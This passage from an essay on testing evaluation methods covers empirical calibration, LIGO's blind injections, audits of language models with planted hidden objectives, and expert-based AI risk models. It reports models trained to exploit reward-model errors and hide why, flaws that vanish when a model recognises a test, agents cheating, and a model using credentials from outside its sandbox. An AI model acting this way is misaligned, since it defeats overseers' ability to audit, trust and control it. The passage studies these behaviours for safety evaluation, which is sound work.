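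Schuemie and colleagues used 50 negative controls for each of four studies. Two studies compared the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, with ingrowing nails as one of the controls, and two examined antidepressants. The researchers also needed positive controls, where the true effect is known and not zero. Real ones are scarce, and doctors who know that a drug causes bleeding prescribe it differently, which changes the data. So the researchers made their own by adding simulated cases among patients on the drug until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. To preserve the biases in the records, they added more cases among the kinds of patients who already tended to have the condition.

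The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true risk ratio, before and after a correction based on the controls.

| Study | True ratio 1, before | True ratio 1, after | True ratio 4, before | True ratio 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment for differences between patients | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, similar patients matched | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
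| Antidepressants, people with bleeding compared with others | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, patients compared with themselves at other times | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 50 controls, so the Monte Carlo error is several percentage points, which is too small to explain a coverage of 6%.

The correction, called empirical calibration, treats the bias in a new result as a random draw from the biases found in the controls. It subtracts the average bias and adds the spread of the biases to the sampling error:

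total standard error = √( sampling error² + spread of the biases² )

The calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio and lets both the average and the spread change with the size of the effect. With the values estimated for the third study in the table, a risk ratio of 2.0 with an interval from 1.8 to 2.2 would become about 1.5, with an interval from 1.0 (no extra risk) to 2.2.

The controls in the table also helped to set the correction, which makes the "after" columns look better than they should. But coverage stayed close to 95% when Schuemie and colleagues left out each negative control in turn, along with the positive controls made from it, and set the correction from the rest. Drug researchers still use the method. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, for example, used up to 60 negative controls per comparison.

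Empirical calibration assumes that the bias in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues also warn that their positive controls reproduce only the recorded differences between patients, so the correction may be too small.

An AI evaluator could borrow the method. Suppose an agent misbehaves 5 percentage points more often when it reads in a memo that nobody is watching, with a standard error of 1 point. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 3 to 7 points. The evaluator then tries 50 changes that ought not to matter, such as a different company name in the memo. If their effects on the misbehavior rate average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points beyond sampling error, the total standard error is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. This widens the interval to about −1 to 11 points, so the memo's apparent effect could be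 just the agent's sensitivity to wording.

### The envelope at LIGO

Physicists took this approach furthest by testing themselves as well as their software. LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* explains that a few members were allowed to secretly add fake signals. The analysts knew this might happen, but not whether or when it would.

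A strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010. To estimate how often noise alone could produce one like it, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave would need to travel between the sites. Any match between the detectors after such a shift is a coincidence, so the shifted data serve as negative controls. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first 100 shifts showed only that such a coincidence was rarer than one in 23 years. The analysts then made every possible shift in multiples of five seconds on four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. Five coincidences were at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Accounting for the six ways the search could find a candidate raised the rate to about one in 7,000 years.

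The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to support it. On 14 March 2011 they opened the sealed envelope that recorded whether the signal was real, and learned that it had been planted.

The analysts had found the planted signal, but some details seemed wrong. Their analysis had pointed to two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, while the signal was supposed to come from a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. The team that made the signal had caused the mismatch by using old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values. Anyone who plants an effect should therefore check that it matches what they intended.

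Recovering a single signal gives almost no information about how many signals the search would miss. Abadie and colleagues measured that separately by adding many simulated signals to the recorded data and counting how many the search found at each distance. The secret test could reveal other problems, such as poor judgement by the staff or awkward interactions between parts of the system. In an earlier run, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), a planted signal fell in data that a quality check had rejected because of seismic noise.

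### A chatbot with a secret objective

AI researchers train known flaws into a model, then give it to auditors, who try to work out what is wrong with it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, planted an objective in Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a second AI system called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot about all 52, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit why. It also exploited the other five, and further errors that the researchers described to it later. This is good evidence that they had planted a general objective of pleasing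 reward models, not just 47 habits.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the objective, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the training data.

Three of the four teams succeeded, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 19% to 99%. The interval assumes the teams' results were independent, but all three successful teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and note that real training data might not contain such a description. The teams also knew from the start that something was wrong with the chatbot, so the exercise could not measure false alarms.

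### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation, it lists ten predictions of what the hidden behaviour might be, and an AI judge decides whether any of them is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each toolset, for a total of 896 audits per toolset.

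| Tools given to the auditing agent | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
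| Chat, plus a helper AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. The "honest" version of a model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Success rates varied widely by behavior and training method. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When models were grouped by training method, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

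The textbook formula, which treats all 896 audits as independent, gives the 35.5% a margin of error of about 3 points. But the audits cover only 14 behaviours. If audits of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.3, the 896 audits carry as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the margin for hidden behaviours of this kind in general is about 14 points. Comparisons between tools are more precise because every tool was tested on the same models, but Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may favour the tools they tuned most.

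### Ten guesses and no clean model

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted flaw, and the agent always makes ten guesses. The agent can't report that a model has no flaw, so these audits can't yield a false-alarm rate. A success means that the agent named the flaw in a model known to have one, which is easier than deciding whether a new model has any flaw.

With ten guesses, an agent can also be right by luck. An agent that never spoke to the model, but whose ten stock guesses included flattery, self-promotion and invented citations, would be right for three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of audits, which is about the average for the hardest group. The real agent clearly learns something from many of the models, but its success rates would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline like this.

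The missing false-alarm rate would be easy to estimate by having the agent audit the original Llama model, without telling it that the model has a flaw and while allowing it to answer "nothing found". However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original model has quirks of its own, which an auditor might correctly report, just as the resting brains contained some real patterns. It would therefore be useful to measure how much more often the agent reports a particular flaw in models that have it than in the original.

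Developers need to know an audit's detection rate and false-alarm rate to interpret a clean result. Suppose one new model in 50 has a hidden flaw, and an audit catches 58% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A clean result then lowers the probability of a flaw from 2% to 0.9%. If the audit caught 90% of flawed models, the probability would fall to 0.2%.

### Easier to find than the real thing?

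A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Marks and colleagues taught their chatbot about reward models with a large number of invented documents. When the chatbot wrote without a prompt, 2.4% of its texts revealed something about the invented errors. In a comment on the study, Marks calls this purely an artefact of the training and thinks the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training data. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals.

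*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines how audit results depend on the way the flawed models were made, using models with planted gender or race bias in clinical decisions. A tool that reads internal activations found less of the bias in gender-biased models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40), which fits the worry that clumsy planting makes flaws easier to find. But among the race-biased models, the tool found more of the bias in those that were more accurate on clinical questions (correlation +0.49). Audits that used only the models' outputs succeeded mostly when a model openly used the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). It would be hard to predict from these results how well the same audit would work on a natural bias.

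An audit that misses easy planted flaws has failed, so low detection rates are more informative than high ones. In *AuditBench*, an agent with ordinary chat missed nearly two thirds of the planted behaviours, so a clean report from that agent should not reassure anyone. The best tool's 87% success rate on the easiest group is much weaker evidence about its ability to find natural flaws.

The reply holds only if planted flaws are easier to find than accidental ones, and they aren't always. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to confess, while a model with an accidental flaw might describe it when asked. Auditors may also use a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 on a model that matters. The low rates are therefore evidence against the combination of agent and tools that produced them, not against auditing in general.

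### Planting a rate

Audits of models with planted flaws don't test error bars, because the auditors have to describe a flaw and give no interval that could be compared with the right answer. To test the interval around a misbehaviour rate, someone has to plant a known rate and check whether the interval contains it.

A known rate of misbehaviour could be planted in an evaluation without training a model. A program would take the records of an agent that behaves well on a set of easy tasks and replace a random 1% of them with records of real misbehaviour. The scorers and analysts would receive the records as usual, without knowing which were planted, and report a rate with an interval. Repeating this at 0%, 1% and 5% would show how often the interval contains the planted rate. If the AI judge missed a fifth of the planted cases at the 1% rate, the estimates would centre on 0.8%, and comparing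 them with the planted rate would reveal the error.

With 200 repetitions at each rate, the Monte Carlo error would be about 1.5 percentage points at 95% coverage. Fresh agent runs for every repetition would be expensive, so a tester might draw from a large stock of recorded runs and repeat only the scoring and analysis. Physicists do something similar when they add simulated signals to recorded data. This method would check the judge, the data handling and the statistics together, but not whether the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

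### When the model recognises the test

Knowing about tests changes how people behave. When LIGO recorded a real signal from merging black holes in September 2015, many of the scientists who knew of it assumed it was another fake, according to a technical document from LIGO. AI evaluations have a further problem that does not arise with black holes, because the model being studied may also be able to detect a test, and may then behave differently.

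Checking an audit against planted flaws gives little protection against missing flaws that disappear when the model detects signs of a test. Before an audit, researchers run tests to check that the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, ran 50 scenarios on each model to confirm that it showed the planted behaviour. A flaw that disappeared whenever the model detected signs of a test would have looked like a failed planting. The collection therefore contains only flaws that are visible in tests, and the detection rate applies only to flaws of that kind.

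Suppose a planted flaw appears in 20% of conversations, whether or not the model identifies them as tests. An auditor who holds 50 conversations is practically certain to see it. A second model has a natural flaw that appears in 20% of the conversations it treats as real, but in only 0.1% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 95% of the auditor's conversations as tests, the flaw appears in 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 1.1%, of them. The auditor then has a 42% chance of seeing the flaw in 50 conversations. If the model identifies every conversation as a test, the chance falls to 5%.

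The error bar also misses the failure rate in real use, which is 20%. With 11 failures in 1,000 test conversations, the exact interval runs from 0.5% to 2.0%. That interval may be good for behaviour in tests, but empirical calibration can't extend it to real use, because the controls would come from the same tests. Schuemie and colleagues assume that the bias in the real question has the same distribution as the biases in the controls, and that assumption no longer holds here.

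Testers can plant flaws that depend on the situation. In one *AuditBench* example, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat. With a tool that gets the model to write the user's messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors can therefore find a conditional flaw if they come across its condition. When the condition is that nobody is testing, they have to create a situation that the model takes for real use.

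Sheshadri and colleagues mention that researchers have also deliberately trained models to recognise evaluations. Auditing such a model would show how much a pipeline misses when the model relies on the clues it learned in that training. A model that learned to recognise tests on its own may rely on different clues. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its forecasts with counts of what the model did in conversations with real users, but it can only do this after release.

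## Risk estimates built on expert judgement

Developers and regulators want a probability for events such as someone starting an epidemic with a chatbot's help. OpenAI can count its model's lies after release, but there is no count of such epidemics, so analysts estimate the probability from expert judgement.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The research nonprofit SaferAI has published one of the most detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a specific scenario, such as criminals using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) against small companies. They then write the yearly harm as a product:

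yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is also a product, found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose 50 groups make 200 attempts each a year, every attempt has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. Then 625 of the 10,000 attempts succeed and the yearly harm is $125 million. If AI raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 60%, the harm rises to $180 million.

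Most of the figures for a world without AI come from incident reports and case studies. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer again, which is called a Delphi study. Software fits a probability distribution to each answer. It then draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats these two steps many times. The spread of the results is the error bar. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors depend on which, handles steps that are alternatives to each other or have a common cause.

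*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a different scenario. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates, playing five experts with different backgrounds.

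Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts have decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

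### What the modellers checked

SaferAI did plant errors in one expert's review of 12 probabilities for one of the cyber models. The researchers had falsified three of the probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but with three errors and one reviewer, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%. The test also covered only the inputs, and a model with sensible inputs can still produce a bad error bar.

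On the ransomware scenario, the simulated and human experts' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and eight of the nine models use only the simulated experts' estimates.

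Other checks tested consistency. The simulated experts' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when they were based on one benchmark rather than a similar one. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

None of these checks measures how often the final range contains the true harm. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

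### Five factors, each uncertain by ten times

Suppose a risk is the product of five factors. For each one, the 90% range runs from a tenth of the best guess to ten times the best guess, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each range then extends one power of ten either way. The range for the product extends

√(5 + 20ρ)

powers of ten either way, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two factors' logarithms, and 20 is the number of ordered pairs. With independent errors this is √5, or 2.24, and 10 to the power of 2.24 is about 170. With a correlation of 0.5 it is √15, or 3.87, which is a factor of about 7,500.

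| Correlation between errors | Correct 90% range, either way | Actual coverage if the analyst assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 times | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 times | 78% |
| 0.5 | 7,500 times | 66% |
| 1 | 100,000 times | 54% |

Modellers split a scenario into more steps to make each one easier to estimate, but this increases the error from assuming that the steps are independent. With ten steps and a correlation of 0.5, a range that assumes independence contains the true value only 52% of the time.

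SaferAI asks for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, so multiplying the steps is legitimate. However, there are good reasons to doubt that the experts' errors are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so someone who underestimates the system will get both steps wrong in the same direction.

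SaferAI's simulation deals with part of this by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert, which allows for some experts being more pessimistic than others about everything. But it can't allow for an error that the whole panel shares. For example, Murray and colleagues note that if the evaluators failed to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system hid it, every risk model that uses their results will underestimate the risk.

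Correlation also changes the average. Suppose there are equally likely to be 10 or 100 attackers, and their chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 55 × 5.5%, or about 3. If the higher chance of success always occurs with the larger number of attackers, the expected number is the average of 0.1 and 10, or about 5. SaferAI's model leaves out this correlation, although its researchers say that more people might attempt an attack that is more likely to work. The correlation can also be negative. If AI mainly attracts beginners, the success rate might be lower when there are more attackers, and a range calculated by assuming independence would be too wide.

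### Looking at the combined result

Experts who see only their own five ranges can't tell what those ranges imply together. A prior predictive check can show them, by simulating results from a model's assumptions to see whether the results look absurd.

Suppose the five-factor model describes one kind of cyberattack in a world without AI, with a central estimate of $100 million a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, one draw in 20 exceeds $750 billion. The cyber report estimates the damage from all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions, so something in the model must be wrong. Either the experts' ranges are too wide or their errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, only about one draw in 450 would be that high, and the analyst might never notice the problem.

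In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, expected harm fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of 2025. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and Murray and colleagues found that this lowered the averages. An analyst could mistake this effect for a benefit of AI, and it can be large. If the middle estimate of the damage stays at $1 million and its 90% range shrinks from ten times either way to three times either way, the average falls from about $2.7 million to $1.25 million.

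The same check works on surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If either all of them happened or none did, it could be as low as 10%. The study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so 85% isn't absurd, but it would be worth asking the experts whether they believe it.

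Historical data can also rule out some estimates. If a certain kind of biological attack hasn't happened in 30 years, and its yearly rate was constant, the rule of three puts that rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. A baseline model that often simulates higher rates needs correcting. This check covers only the risk before AI, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about how AI changes the risk.

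### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Analysts can't score an expert's estimate of a future catastrophe, but they can score the same expert on related questions whose answers they already know. The Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke built a method on this, called the classical model, which analysts have used for risks from volcanoes to nuclear accidents. It works roughly like this:

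1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for around ten questions from the field. The analysts know the answers and the experts don't.
2. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by at least as much.
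3. An information score rewards narrow ranges.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor.

Ten questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contained the true answer 90% of the time would get five or fewer of ten right only 0.2% of the time. Ten questions are too few to detect milder overconfidence reliably, since an expert whose 90% ranges had 80% coverage would still get nine or ten right 38% of the time.

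The main dispute is whether the weights improve estimates on new questions. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, argued in 2008 that scoring the weighted panel on the questions that set the weights overstates its performance, and he found no clear advantage on questions held back. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 with an analysis of 33 later studies. They set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and the weighted panel beat a simple average in 26 of the studies. That result used a score that combines calibration with narrowness, and the simple average did better on calibration alone. This seems a serious drawback for a safety estimate, where a range that is too narrow does the most harm.

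Even so, the scores are useful without the weights, because they show how overconfident a panel is. SaferAI gave its experts some calibration exercises, but its simulation weights every expert equally. The cyber report instead compares how wide each expert's ranges are with how far their best guesses are from the group average. An expert who disagrees with the group ought to be less certain, and the correlation between width and distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. As the report notes, this comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because all the experts might be far from the truth.

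### Language models in place of experts

Simulated experts are easier to test because researchers can ask them hundreds of questions. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models had to give a range at a stated confidence level.

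On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the ranges contained the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, they did so 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they had access to only part of the distribution of possible answers, without the extremes.

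They also corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. For half of the questions, they measured how far the true answer fell outside the model's range. They then extended every new range at both ends by a distance large enough to cover about 99% of those questions. On the other half, the extended ranges contained the true answer about as often as intended. The method guarantees this only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so a correction learned from questions about pennies may not suit estimates of ransomware damage. Past cybercrime statistics would be a better source of questions.

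The commercial models in the study were small and cheap, and newer systems may well do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably match the best human forecasters on its benchmark. But a system can give good probabilities for events and still give too narrow a range when it estimates a quantity. Anyone who uses a language model as an expert can run a test like FermiEval on that exact model and prompt at little cost.

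### A recovery test for the whole panel

The software that combines experts' answers needs a separate test, because scoring individual experts doesn't test it. A tester can invent the true value of every factor and simulate a panel whose members estimate these values with some error. The software combines their estimates as usual, and the tester counts how often the final range contains the true harm.

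Suppose the whole panel shares an error in the final risk with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Each expert also has an individual error with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and states a range that allows only for that error. If the software mixes the experts' distributions with equal weights, its 90% range will contain the true risk only about three quarters of the time. Disagreement within the panel widens the range a little but gives no information about the shared error, so nine hundred experts would do hardly better than nine.

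SaferAI describes no check of this kind. Such a test would show how large a shared error the method can tolerate, but not how large the shared error of real experts is. The best evidence for that comes from their past forecasts.

### Forecasts scored against events

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress.

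The record for 2025 alone looks better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. SaferAI's cyber models depend on two benchmarks, and Cybench is one of them. In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, which most of its experts had not expected before 2030.

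These forecasts cover what AI can do, not how much harm follows, so they test only one part of a risk estimate. They suggest that forecasters often err in the same direction, and when that happens, multiplying their ranges as if they were independent gives the wrong result.

Forecasts of rare disasters take far longer to score. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, both will probably look right for decades. Even at 1% a year, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without a catastrophe.

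Checking such estimates against real accidents is slow, as nuclear power shows. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of such methods, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of meltdown accidents was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. There had been at least three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

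Half a century of reactor operation doesn't settle whether the study's central estimate was too low. The study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design. American reactors have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and at the study's rate the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years was about 18%.

Critics challenged the error bands much sooner. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the error bands were too narrow. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, which shows how badly a calculation can go wrong if it treats failures as independent.

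Researchers may get quicker feedback on AI risk models by testing smaller predictions. Murray and colleagues propose registering forecasts for uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI help, before the results come in. One of their models also predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark, and security companies should be able to see this increase. Testing the models against older data is harder. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources disagree widely about the damage from past attacks, and that attacks made without AI help are becoming difficult to find for comparison.

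### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some reports conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a report gives only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and accounts for nearly all of the reader's total estimate.

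One in 1,000 is a generous view of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers never face retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though lives depended on the arithmetic. They divide the ways an argument can fail into three, so that the chance that it is sound is

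P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Multiplying 99%, 90% and 98% gives 87%, so an analysis that looks good at every level would still have a 13% chance of a flaw.

A flawed argument could overstate a moderate risk as easily as understate it. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, so correcting nearly any mistake that matters will raise the estimate. The possibility of a flawed argument is therefore little reason to raise a survey's estimate of 10%.

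A better objection is that the formula depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually even harder to estimate. If the reader in the example had put it at one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk would be only two in a billion, and the correction would be a factor of two instead of a thousand. Nobody can check either value, so the formula gives a reason to distrust tiny probabilities but not a reliable replacement for them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the formula this way. It reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster, and argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

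An error bar calculated within an argument can't fully include the chance that the argument itself is flawed. A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it would fail for different reasons. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Two risk models built on the same panel's answers aren't independent in this way, because a mistake in those answers can affect both.

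### Using the structure without trusting the numbers

Defenders of these models don't usually claim that the numbers are accurate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. On this view, risk managers without a rough model would be relying on guesses whose reasoning is hidden. Building a model makes people write down each step, so an expert who rejects the conclusion can point to the estimate that led to it. Planners can also concentrate defences on the step where attackers most often fail. These benefits don't depend on the final range having the right coverage.

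Jackson and colleagues go further and suggest that rankings may be more reliable than absolute figures. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly harm and still rank the same defence as the most effective. This makes sense because a shared error cancels in a comparison. If every estimate of yearly harm is ten times too high, a defence that halves one step's chance of success still halves the total.

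The error cancels only if it affects both options equally. SaferAI's simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which added to the apparent fall in harm in two of the nine scenarios. A recovery test could count how often a model ranks defences correctly, which seems a more achievable standard than 90% coverage of the total harm.

A developer who wants to show that a risk is below a safety threshold can't rely on rankings, because that claim depends on the absolute size of the risk. Workshop participants also warned that many current methods give something like a lower bound on the risk, since they add up only the scenarios someone chose to model.

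## Which safety claims rest on untested procedures

Developers claim that a risk is below a safety threshold in two kinds of document: system cards, the long reports on how they tested a new model, and separate risk reports. Outsiders can seldom repeat the evaluations, but they can check whether a claim comes with an error bar and whether anyone has published a test of the method behind it. A four-step scale is enough to sort the claims:

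1. The evaluators state no uncertainty, or state it only in words.
2. They give an interval, but nobody has published a test of the method for this design, meaning this number of tasks, runs per task and kind of scorer.
3. Someone has tested the method on simulated data of this design with a known answer.
4. Someone has tested the pipeline on planted effects, or on real cases whose answer they knew independently.

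The steps record how far people have tested a method, so a method that failed its test can still be at a high step. The brain-scan software, for example, was tested at step 4 and failed. A step also applies to a formula only under the study design in which it was tested. The Wilson interval is at step 3 for independent runs, but that result doesn't cover 1,000 runs of 25 scenarios, because runs of the same scenario may not be independent.

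The table lists eight claims from 2026. "None found" means that no published figure or test was found. The evaluators may still have produced one, since companies keep much of their work private and people often quote a rate without the interval calculated for it.

| Claim | Procedure and sample size | Stated uncertainty | Published test of the method | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Runs in a deliberately weakened sandbox; sample size not found | None found | None found | 1 |
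| Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases | UK AI Security Institute test of a pre-release version; sample size not found | None found | None found | 1 |
| Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model | Gray Swan's tests on 25 scenarios; runs per scenario not found | None found | None found | 1 |
| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | Repeated runs in a UK AI Security Institute hacking evaluation | None found, but the counts allow an interval | None found | 1 |
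| Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours | METR's curve, fitted to 228 tasks with six to eight attempts each | 95% bootstrap interval | None found for the horizon | 2 |
| Mythos 5.2 has not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold | Judgement, partly from exercises with 16 participants per scenario | "Some uncertainty", for the preceding version | None found | 1 |
| The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026 | Anthropic's argument in eight claims | Words such as "unlikely" | Outside review, but no known-answer test found | 1 |
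| No other incident as severe as four known ones | Anthropic's two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts | None found | The scan found the four known incidents again | 4 |

Most of the claims concern Anthropic's models, but a list drawn from another developer's documents might be no better. None of the eight claims is at step 3, although simulation is the kind of test that takes the fewest resources.

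### From 3.3% to 3.1%

The 3.1% comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which Pogorelec (2026) described in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* when the model was released in November. A sandbox is a closed-off environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

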